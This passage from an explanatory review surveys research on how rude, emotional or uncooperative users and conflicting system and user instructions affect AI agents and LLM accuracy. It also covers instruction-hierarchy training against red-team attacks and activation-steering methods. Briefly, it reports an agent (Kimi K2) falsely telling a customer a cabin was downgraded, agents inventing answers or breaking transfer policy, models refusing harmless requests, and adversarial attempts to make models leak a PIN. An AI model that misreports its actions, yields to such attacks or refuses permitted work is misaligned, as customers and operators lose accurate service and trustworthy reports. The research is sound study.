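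In one pair of conversations, the customer's cooperation changes along with the tone. The customer wants to downgrade several business-class bookings to economy. The ordinary customer confirms the plan, and Kimi K2 carries it out. The sceptical one asks why it should "even bother" giving details and hands them over grudgingly. Kimi K2 then sends the booking system an update that still specifies business class, but tells the customer that the cabin is now economy. The false report is the agent's own fault, but the customer had also made the job harder by holding back information. The ordinary customer isn't a neutral control either, since its instructions describe it as a bit angry but willing to cooperate. The drops in τ-Trait therefore reflect the combined effect of tone and reduced cooperation.

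Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of anger. They gave GPT-4o 20 tasks based on real conversations with buyers of furniture and home appliances, and varied the simulated customer's anger, patience and clarity separately. GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time with a calm, patient and clear customer. The rate fell to 55.0% when the customer was angry, 48.1% when impatient, 45.0% when vague, and 40.0% when all three.

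The difference for anger is two conversations out of 60, which could easily be chance. Across the four pairs of conditions that differ only in anger, the average loss is about 2 points, compared with 6 for impatience and 8 for vagueness. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger losses to impatient customers leaving before the agent has what it needs and vague ones not supplying the terms its tools require. They also write that anger can push the agent into making up answers instead of looking them up, but do not report how often this happens.

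Lost information cannot fully explain why agents do worse with difficult customers, however. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who always gave every necessary fact, and reran any conversation in which one was missing. Some of these customers asked for impossible services, chatted about other things or sent half-finished messages. The impatient ones became abusive or threatening when the agent failed or took too long, and stayed cynical afterwards. Agents still did significantly worse with uncooperative customers, and impatience exposed weaknesses in how agents managed the conversation. Because the impatient customers became angry only after a failure or delay, the experiment tests how agents recover from trouble more than how they handle a customer who arrives angry.

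Shim and colleagues also found that agents transferred difficult customers to human staff excessively. They dropped eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer, because an agent could have passed those just by giving up. τ-Bench's policies allow a transfer only when the agent cannot handle the request itself, so an unnecessary transfer breaks an instruction. Of all the failures in these studies, this is the clearest case of difficult customers pushing agents to break an explicit rule. Unlike Claudius, which was generous to customers, these agents handed them off.

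### When the policy is ambiguous

All these policies are fairly precise, but real ones often are not. Amazon accepts returns of items in "unused condition", which leaves open whether a kettle boiled once qualifies. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around such gaps in Amazon's policy and paired each with ten simulated customers, giving 400 scenarios for each of four agents.

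The four agents reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and four different outcomes in 13.3%. When Borkakoty and colleagues repeated some scenarios with the same agent, two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, and two runs of gpt-oss-120b only 28.6%. Every scenario has more than one defensible outcome, so most of this variation comes from agents using their discretion.

Even so, the customer's personality had very little measured influence. Borkakoty and colleagues scored how far each result favoured the customer's goals over the company's interests, then correlated that score with personality traits. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations were 0.109 for neuroticism, 0.077 for extraversion and −0.054 for agreeableness, so more neurotic and more extraverted customers did slightly better and more agreeable ones slightly worse. Squaring the largest correlation gives 0.012,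 which means neuroticism accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of results. Even that 1% may be due to other differences between the customers, since there were only ten and they also varied in speaking style, age, income and purchase history.

The manner that the developers gave the agent had a more visible effect. All four models refused refunds more often when playing a "direct" agent than when playing a "very helpful" one. The association between assigned manner and refusals was still modest, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A business that worries about loud customers getting better deals might first review how its system prompt describes the agent's manner.

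It is still unclear whether ambiguity amplifies the customer's influence. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent a definite rule for each ambiguity, its adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. But the personality correlations come from the ambiguous version, and a comparison would need the same correlations under definite rules. Even then, the correlations are so small that detecting a difference would take far more than ten customers.

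## Rude, polite and threatening wording in exam questions

An exam question has one right answer, and an insult before the question doesn't help identify it. In a series of experiments, researchers told models to reply with a single letter and changed only the words before the question. A model that picks B when the answer is C has still followed the instruction, so any effect of tone here is a change in accuracy.

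### A gap of two questions

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, each in five versions ranging from very polite to very rude. The very polite versions opened with lines such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with lines such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral versions had no opening line. Over ten runs, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose with rudeness, from 80.8% on the very polite versions to 81.4% on the polite, 82.2% on the neutral, 82.8% on the rude and 84.8% on the very rude.

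Each question is worth 2 points, so the 4-point gap between the extremes comes to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported a p-value of 0.0, because they ran their significance test on the ten runs and GPT-4o gave much the same answers every time, scoring between 80 and 82% in every very polite run. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o would probably produce the gap again on these 50 questions, but it gives little evidence about other questions. If we count questions instead of runs, and rudeness turned two wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else, the result is unsurprising, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

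The gap did not last when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the same questions for a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.6% on the very rude versions and 82.2% on the very polite ones. Its score on the neutral versions, which have no added wording, fell from 82.2% to 80.4%. That drop, on unchanged questions, was almost half as large as the original tone effect.

They also tested three other models on the 50 questions. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano scored at least 99.2% in every tone, too close to 100% for an effect of tone to show. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best on very rude questions, at 92%, and worst on neutral ones, at 84%.

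### Threats on 570 questions

For a larger test, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They added two tones, flattery and threats. One threat read "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% on neutral questions to 71.2% on threatening ones, a loss of about 63 questions, which is too many to attribute to a few odd items. Flash Lite fell from 70.9% on neutral questions to 60.5% on flattering ones and 64.2% on threatening ones. Because it gave practically identical answers in every run, Dobariya and Kumar had to test its results question by question, and both drops were still highly significant. It no longer appeared to benefit from rude wording, scoring 3.9 points lower on very rude questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on threatening questions, though its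 scores varied by only 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions.

Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions selected the same way. This time they asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and they rewrote the seven openings so that each was 18 to 25 words long.

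| Model | One-letter answers: neutral | One-letter answers: threatening | One-letter answers: spread over seven tones | Step-by-step answers: neutral | Step-by-step answers: threatening | Step-by-step answers: spread over seven tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 2.1 points | 87.8% | 88.7% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 11.1 points | 86.4% | 86.9% | 0.8 points |
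| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 1.3 points | 90.1% | 88.6% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 12.5 points | 88.2% | 87.0% | 3.0 points |

The effect of a threat reversed in three of the four models, and GPT-5-nano's large penalty disappeared. Either change in the method could be responsible. In the one-letter experiment, the neutral questions had no opening while one of the flattering openings ran to 31 words, so length and tone varied together. Step-by-step reasoning may matter more, because a model that works through the problem first will often favor one answer much more strongly by the time it gives the letter, so a small effect from the wording is less likely to change its choice.

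The rewritten openings introduced a new problem because some of them change the request as well as the tone. The rude one includes "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one asks for a single letter, although the system prompt demands full reasoning. GPT-4o's replies were 23% shorter with the rude opening than with the flattering one, but this may only be because it partly obeyed the request for brevity.

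### Other experiments disagree on the direction

In an older study, *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness on 5,700 English exam questions. Llama 2's score fell from 51.3% at the second-rudest level to 28.4%, close to guessing, at the rudest, where the prompt called the model a scumbag. GPT-3.5 fell from 57.1% to 51.9% between the same two levels, while GPT-4's score barely changed. Some of the lost points may come from refusals, since Yin and colleagues note that models may decline to answer very disrespectful prompts.

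In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models did slightly worse with rude wording. They took very polite and very rude openings from Dobariya and Kumar's first experiment and gave 1,446 questions to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They averaged the ten runs of each question before comparing tones, so that repeated runs did not count as extra evidence. Very rude wording did worse in 27 of its 36 comparisons and better in five, but the differences were mostly small. Only four of the 54 comparisons between tones on individual subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Llama 4 Scout's loss looks real, however, because it scored 1.9 points lower with very rude wording than with neutral across the three humanities subjects (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1).

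The best tone may also depend on the language. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) built a prompt collection called PLUM and gathered 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. In Spanish, all five scored highest when the prompt was a blunt challenge like "Seriously? You don't already know?" In Hindi, deferential prompts did best on average. In English, plain commands had the highest average and friendly requests the lowest, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with friendly requests. The finding that politeness improves replies by up to 11% comes from Llama 3 in English, and it compares polite with impolite earlier conversation, regardless of the current prompt's tone.

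PLUM's score averages eight automatic ratings of the text, such as readability, grammar and conciseness. None of them measures whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer can outscore a correct one if it is better written. The results therefore do not show whether rudeness makes models more or less accurate.

### Single questions swing widely

A small average difference can hide large effects on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 doctoral-level science questions 100 times each, with prompts that began either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The polite version scored 61 points higher on one question, while the order scored 63 points higher on another. Across all the questions, these effects cancelled out, leaving no significant difference between the two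 wordings.

These swings help explain why the 50-question results were so unstable. The 20 largest that Meincke and colleagues list are enough by themselves to give the effect a standard deviation of about 12 points between questions. With that much variation, the random choice of questions typically shifts the average effect by $12/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.7$ points on a 50-question test and by 0.5 points on a 570-question one. A 4-point gap on 50 questions is then only a little larger than chance often produces. This is a rough guide, because the effect may vary more on doctoral-level questions than on easier ones.

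Wording changes unrelated to tone can affect accuracy more than tone does. When Meincke and colleagues dropped a line telling GPT-4o how to format its answer, the share of questions it got right on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 points. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences, such as angry or frightened remarks, before school mathematics problems. Across four models and six emotions, accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.5 points. Paraphrasing the problem itself lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, though some of that drop may have occurred because a paraphrase can make a problem harder or less clear. On medical questions, going from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference. The effects of emotional sentences varied most on a test of social situations, where a person's feelings are closer to the subject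 of the question.

### "This is very important to my career"

The idea that emotional appeals improve answers goes back to *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called EmotionPrompt. The method adds one of 11 phrases, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it with six models on 45 tasks and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another.

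Their own averages show a much smaller gain. On the first set, without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 51.65 with the plain prompt and an average of 51.98 across the 11 emotional phrases. The score reaches 55.24 only if one picks the best phrase after seeing the results. Picking the best of 11 produces a gain even when none of the phrases works. If each phrase's score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 11 would be about 3.2 points above their average, almost exactly the difference here. The 2-point spread is an assumption, so some of the gain could still be real.

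Later results are no more promising. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) reports that human-written encouragement raised factual accuracy by 2.2% and that anger lowered it by 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues had some success with a small program that chose an emotion for each question. Its gains were more consistent than the average result of using one emotion for every question, which fits the finding that wording helps on some questions and hurts on others.

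Li, Wang and colleagues tried to find out why their phrases might work. They estimated how much each word contributed to the output of a small model, Flan-T5-Large, and found that positive words such as "success" contributed a lot. But on average, the emotional phrases lowered that model's score on the first set of tasks from 25.25 to 22.93, so a word can evidently influence the output strongly without improving it.

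### Similarity, routing and distraction

In their first paper, Dobariya and Kumar suggested that models may do better on prompts that resemble their training text. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Dobariya and Kumar did not measure the perplexity of their openings. Their idea also seems to predict the wrong result, since "Please answer the following question" must be a far more common way to introduce an exam question than "Hey gofer, figure this out".

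Dobariya and Kumar's second paper proposes that tone switches models between modes of reasoning. Under this *routing* hypothesis, a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash think harder, while GPT-5-nano treats it as possible abuse and puts its effort into safety checks. They call these modes speculative. Their evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. They also point out that Gemini 2.5 models contain a router, but it chooses which parts of the network process each token, not how long the model reasons.

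The step-by-step experiment bears on both predictions, though it was not designed to test them. GPT-5-nano did no worse when threatened with permanent termination, which counts against the idea that threats trigger safety checks that hurt performance. Threats no longer helped Gemini 2.5 Flash in this experiment, for which Kumar and Dobariya had switched off its hidden reasoning. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the threat had also changed.

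They came closest to finding a mechanism when they compared Flash Lite's written reasoning on 25 questions that it answered correctly after the neutral opening but incorrectly after the rude one. In about 20 of these, the rude opening led it to settle on a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. On one physics question, it wrote 435 tokens after the rude opening and 10,358 after the neutral one. But across all 570 questions, the rude opening made its replies 35% longer, so less reasoning cannot be the general explanation.

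Distraction is a simpler possible explanation. Extra words compete with the question for the model's attention, and irrelevant ones may lower accuracy whatever their tone. This fits Flash Lite, whose accuracy fell most with flattery, the tone with the longest openings, but not GPT-5-nano, whose accuracy fell much more with threats than with flattery. Separating distraction from tone requires a control with irrelevant, unemotional text of the same length. The one-letter experiment had no such control. None of these teams measured whether a threat activates emotion concepts inside the model.

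### Strictness in newer models

None of these exam experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, and the most recent evidence comes from a different task. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models rate how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They measured agreement with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Switching from neutral wording to the rudest or most deferential wording changed kappa by at most 0.008 for GPT-5.5, 0.012 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.023 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose kappa of 0.430 rose by about 0.05 at both extremes.

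Zhang and Li also tested an explanation, which is that tone makes a model stricter or more lenient without making it any better at judging. Let $\Delta$ be how far a model's average rating with neutral wording lies above the human average, and $D$ how far a new tone moves it. The change in its distance from the human standard is

$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta| .$$

DeepSeek's ratings were 0.54 too generous on average. If a tone lowers them by 0.20, $A$ is −0.20 and agreement should rise. For a model that was too strict, the same change would reduce agreement. Zhang and Li calculated $A$ on half of the queries and the change in agreement on the other half, and found the predicted relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.68. This could explain why rudeness appears to help in one study and hurt in another, at least where models give ratings. It doesn't explain the exam results, because multiple-choice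 questions have no scale of leniency.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that a harsh tone improves answers by making a model reason more. Rude prompts more than doubled the reasoning tokens of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its agreement with the human ratings was lowest with those prompts. The rude prompts also told the models not to bother with explanations, so tone and instructions again varied together.

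Zhang and Li wrote three versions of every tone. One deferential version cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but the other two, which a politeness classifier rated the same, had no such effect. With only one version per tone, Zhang and Li might have concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash does badly when people are too polite.

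## When the system prompt and the user ask for opposite things

A customer can contradict the system prompt without showing emotion. If the prompt requires answers of at least ten sentences and the customer asks for fewer than five, the assistant cannot satisfy both. Researchers use conflicts like this to measure how much authority a business's instruction has when the customer is neither angry nor pleading.

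### The ranking that developers promise

AI developers try to settle such conflicts by training their models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI's own general instructions come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. They define the rule as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and works down the ranks. If $S$ is the set of replies still allowed and $A$ the set that the next source would accept, then

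$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S \cap A & \text{if that leaves at least one reply,} \\ S & \text{if it leaves none.} \end{cases}$$

An instruction therefore either narrows the set of acceptable replies or has no effect. Under the clothing shop's rule, "No refunds after 30 days", an acceptable reply on day 34 can't grant a refund, so the model should ignore a customer's demand for one. It should still answer in Spanish if the customer asks, because many acceptable replies could be in Spanish. If one message contains both requests, the formula read literally discards both, because it treats everything a source asks for as one set. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instruction, so this customer should get a refusal in Spanish.

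OpenAI's Model Spec assigns levels of authority to OpenAI's own policies as well as to instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help making a bomb, which is prohibited by a rule that neither users nor developers can override, unlike a default. The current version updates the chain of command and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

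Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls those whose instructions Claude should take into account *principals*: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority and explains that each principal warrants a different degree of trust. But Claude should consider more than rank. Anthropic also issues specific guidelines, and wants Claude to recognise that Anthropic's deeper intention is for Claude to behave safely and ethically.

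Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, which at first ranked only system, user and tool messages. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) says they trained models to follow compatible instructions and ignore conflicting ones from lower ranks. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge*, notes that this made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow the ranking better and resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads.

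### Ten sentences or fewer than five

A year later, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that six widely used models often failed to follow the ranking. They added two contradictory demands to each of 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. In one pair, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Other pairs set English against French, capitals against lower case, and at least 300 words against fewer than 50. The last two pairs concerned which keywords to use and how often.

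Geng and colleagues tested every pair of conflicting instructions in both directions, so in half of the sentence-count prompts the instruction to give a short answer was in the system prompt and the instruction to give a long one was in the user message. There were 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts, and they also wrote a longer, more detailed version of each.

The models complied 75 to 91% of the time when the prompt contained only one demand. When the system prompt and the user made opposite demands, the models obeyed the system prompt in 10 to 46% of replies, averaged over several layouts. The table gives the results for the short prompts. In the last column, the user's message contained both demands, numbered, and the user told the model to follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2.

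| Model | One demand alone | System prompt against user | System prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" | Numbered demands with a stated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
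| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

Some of these failures may be reasonable readings of a vague prompt. A business that asks for ten sentences might only be setting a default that customers can change. Adding the line "You must always follow this constraint" rules out that reading. The line helped GPT-4o a good deal but Qwen hardly at all, so vagueness explains the failures only partly at best.

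The last column shows that the models could apply an explicit ranking but were much worse at inferring it from the role markers. A business cannot make the ranking explicit by numbering its customers' demands in advance.

A reply can also fail both demands, for instance with seven sentences. Geng and colleagues therefore define the *priority adherence ratio*, which counts only replies that satisfy exactly one of the demands:

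$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2} .$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of replies that satisfy only the higher-ranked demand, and $R_2$ the share that satisfy only the lower-ranked one. GPT-4o mini's ratio was 47.5%. Together with its 42.7% in the table, this implies that it obeyed only the user in about 47% of replies and neither side in about 10%.

Every pair ran in both directions, so a model that ignored roles and, for example, always wrote in English would score 50%. Claude scored 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%, which means both followed the user far more often than a model that ignored roles would.

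Models may favor the user's demand because instruction tuning mostly teaches them to answer the user's latest message. This may be a better explanation than the demand's position right beside the task. When Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system prompt, which should have removed the advantage of that position, five of the six models followed the system prompt even less.

The models also had strong habits of their own. Geng and colleagues measured these by putting both demands in the user's message without any ranking and averaging over the two orders. The *constraint bias* compares how often a model then satisfies demand $c_1$ and demand $c_2$:

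$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}} .$$

A bias of 0 means no preference, and a bias of 0.5 means that the model satisfies $c_1$ three times as often as $c_2$. Many biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lower case to capitals and longer texts to those with fewer than five sentences, so a system prompt that demands ten sentences matches the model's existing preference, while one that demands fewer than five goes against it. Rana found a similar pattern with forbidden words, which the model used most often when it was most likely to have used them without the ban. A model trained to be obliging could have the same kind of bias towards granting refunds, but a test of sentence counts cannot detect it.

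The models rarely mentioned that the demands conflicted. Qwen did so in 0.1% of replies and Llama 70B, which did so most often, in 20.3%. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of replies. In those, it almost never obeyed only the user (0.7%), followed the system prompt about half the time, and satisfied neither demand in the rest. When Llama 70B mentioned the conflict, it obeyed only the user in 38% of replies. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's hierarchy training, which seems plausible because recognising a conflict only helps a model that has learned how to handle it.

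### A CEO, a journal and a majority

In a later version of *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped the system prompt and put both demands in one user message. They attributed each demand to a different source, pairing a CEO with an intern, an article in *Nature* with a personal blog, or a large majority with a minority. The table shows how often three models followed the source with more standing, again counting only replies that satisfied exactly one demand.

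| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing influences models more than the system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn social hierarchies from pretraining data, where CEOs and expert majorities are common, but encounter the system role only later in training.

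However, this comparison overstates the effect of the social cues. Geng and colleagues swapped the labels between the two demands, so a model that ignored the labels would score 50%. The CEO label hardly affected Qwen, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the majority label scored clearly above 50% in all three models. Much of the gap between social cues and roles therefore comes from Qwen and Claude strongly favouring the user over the system prompt.

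A model that follows the CEO in this experiment also breaks no instruction, because both demands come from the same user, who has given it a sensible reason to choose one of them. A business would worry about a customer who uses a title that isn't theirs against the system prompt, as the reporter with forged company documents did at the newsroom shop. The experiment never tested a social cue against a system prompt.

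### What happens inside one small model

Zeng looked for the causes inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 120,000 prompts built on the same conflicts. Zeng first used *probing*, which trains a simple classifier to detect information in a model's internal state. The classifiers used the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, to predict whether the reply would satisfy the higher-ranked demand, the lower-ranked one or neither.

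By about the tenth layer, the classifiers predicted the outcome well, with an AUC above 0.89 in every setting (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This does not prove that the choice between the two instructions had already been made by then. If Llama nearly always writes in English, a classifier can predict which side Llama will follow just by detecting which side asked for English.

Zeng also compared the directions that the classifiers used. The directions for CEOs, journals and majorities were similar, but the direction for system versus user was nearly unrelated to all three. If the model had one general signal for authority, all four should have been similar.

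The second method, *logit attribution*, estimates how much each part of the prompt raises or lowers the score of the first token in the reply. For one attention head, the contribution of position $j$ to the score of token $y$ is

$$c_j = \alpha_j \, \langle w_y, W_O v_j \rangle ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector that the position supplies, $W_O$ the table that carries the head's output back into the model, and $w_y$ the vector for the token $y$. Zeng added up these contributions over all heads and layers, separately for the words of each demand.

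The system prompt's demand contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of system–user prompts, whereas the majority's demand contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of prompts with a majority. The two demands pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system–user prompts and 16% of majority prompts. Zeng interprets the higher rate as a sign that the model detected the conflict between system and user more strongly, but then mostly failed to resolve it in the system prompt's favour. However, the method only covers the first token. An opening "Je" shows that a reply is in French rather than English, but almost any first word can begin a text of four sentences or of ten.

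For the third method, steering, Zeng subtracted the model's average internal state on system–user prompts from its average on prompts with a majority. Adding this difference to the model's internal state on a new system–user prompt should make the model treat the system prompt more like a majority and so obey it more.

Zeng tested this with the question "What is the capital of China?" At first the system prompt demanded fewer than five words and the user more than 30, and then Zeng swapped the two instructions. Adding the vector made the answer shorter both times. If it had strengthened the higher-ranked instruction, the second answer should have become longer. In a summary of *Who is In Charge*, Zeng describes the effect as role-agnostic, meaning that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, regardless of who had given it.

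This is weak evidence against a simple "authority detector", an internal dial that businesses could turn up to make a model respect its system prompt. The test used one question whose natural answer is one word, and a random vector of the same size also shortened the answer in the first case. The unrelated directions that Zeng found with the classifiers are better evidence because they rest on far more prompts.

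### Job titles and stated precedence

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found that an impressive background mattered little unless the prompt also spelled out who should defer to whom. Barkett had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), showed each the other's rating, and let both revise. A copy counted as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

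In a pilot, Barkett described the two copies' credentials and expertise, much as experiments with people do. The lower-status copy deferred 6 percentage points more often than the higher-status copy, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Barkett then called one copy the senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. The trainee deferred in 59% of trials and the leader in 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the prompts gave both copies equal standing, the gap was under 2 points.

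Barkett concludes that models treat a doctorate as information about expertise and "your partner's judgement takes precedence" as an instruction. This fits the last column of Geng and colleagues' first table, where a stated ranking worked where role markers had not. Barkett's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the influence of *Nature* on GPT-4o mini, which received no explicit ranking. The tasks may explain the difference. Barkett's copies had already judged the review and needed a reason to change that judgement, whereas Geng and colleagues' models had to choose between two arbitrary demands, so even a weak hint could decide the outcome.

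Telling models which one had precedence did not always work either. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and made the older model senior, both models deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett suggests that the models detected which one was more capable. But two copies of the same model will often give identical ratings, leaving nothing to defer on. More frequent disagreement in mixed pairs could alone explain why deference rose.

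### Harder training in 2026

OpenAI has since used a more demanding method to teach the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries replies and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each exercise contains a simple higher-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi". A second model, without safety training, writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tests drafts on the current GPT-5-Mini and revises them based on the results, so the attacks become harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improves. A short program then checks each reply against the rule.

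Guo and colleagues kept the rules easy so that failures would reflect the conflict between instructions rather than a lack of skill. A model that writes nine sentences when the system prompt requires ten may just be bad at counting. They also included harmless requests that merely look forbidden, and gave no credit for refusing them. When they left these requests out, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive requests was 0.61 instead of 0.77. A shop assistant with the same fault would correctly refuse a refund on day 34 but might also refuse one on day 29, when the customer is still entitled to it.

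| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows system message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Follows developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| Follows system message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Follows format rules in the system prompt (System IFEval) | 92% | 96% |
| Withstands paid human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Wins against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |
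| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Even before the extra training, GPT-5-Mini scored far above the rates in *Control Illusion*. The tests differ, so comparing the scores gives only a rough measure of progress, but the 10 to 46% reported in 2025 is not a good description of current models. GPT-5-Mini is a small model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

The human attackers were 127 remote workers, who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and rule they broke. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The program that judged these attacks recorded only whether the rule held, so the results do not distinguish workers who begged from those who posed as administrators. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini,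 and the attacker's success rate kept climbing, so a patient opponent could still find weaknesses.

User preference may have fallen slightly because people like a model less once it stops yielding to them. That would fit the idea that preference training is part of what makes models give in. But the preference score mainly reflects the style of ordinary answers, so the loss may have nothing to do with how the model handles conflicting instructions.

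For businesses that cannot retrain a model, Guo and colleagues tested repeating the higher-ranked rule after the user's message. This made the original GPT-5-Mini somewhat more robust but slightly weakened its other abilities. With the trained model, such additions improved robustness less and weakened other abilities more, and some made both worse.

### Editing the model's memory of the prompt

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, achieved large gains without any training. When a model reads a prompt, it stores a value vector for every position in every attention head and uses it again for each new token. Their method, V-Steer, edits these stored vectors once, before the reply begins. It uses logit attribution to find the heads in which the user's demand contributes more to the first token than the system prompt's does. In those heads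 it enlarges the value vectors of the system prompt's demand and shrinks those of the user's:

$$\text{Att} = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(m_j v_j), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 + \gamma_+ & \text{for the system prompt's demand,} \\ 1 - \gamma_- & \text{for the user's demand,} \\ 1 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attention head gives the system prompt's instruction a weight of 0.2 and the user's a weight of 0.6. If V-Steer doubles the first value vector and cuts the second to a quarter, the effect is the same as weights of 0.4 and 0.15, so the system prompt now has more influence. Changing the attention weights directly would be messier because raising one lowers all the others. It can also make the model up to 2.4 times slower, whereas V-Steer hardly affects speed.

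On *Control Illusion*'s short prompts, V-Steer raised obedience to the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama 8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama 70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" had not raised any model in this group above 32%. Much of V-Steer's success probably comes from working on the particular words in conflict, whereas Zeng's earlier steering pushed every prompt in one fixed direction.

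V-Steer cannot determine which source should have authority, so someone must mark which words to strengthen and which to suppress. Zeng and colleagues also used it to weaken the influence of the CEO, the journal and the majority, and obedience to those sources fell from 31–61% to 8–23%. Marking the words is easy when a user writes "fewer than five sentences", but a customer's plea may mix the demand for a refund with the date of purchase and a reason that the shop would accept. Suppressing the whole message could hide facts that the rule depends on. V-Steer also needs access to the model's internal state, which a business that rents a closed model does not have.

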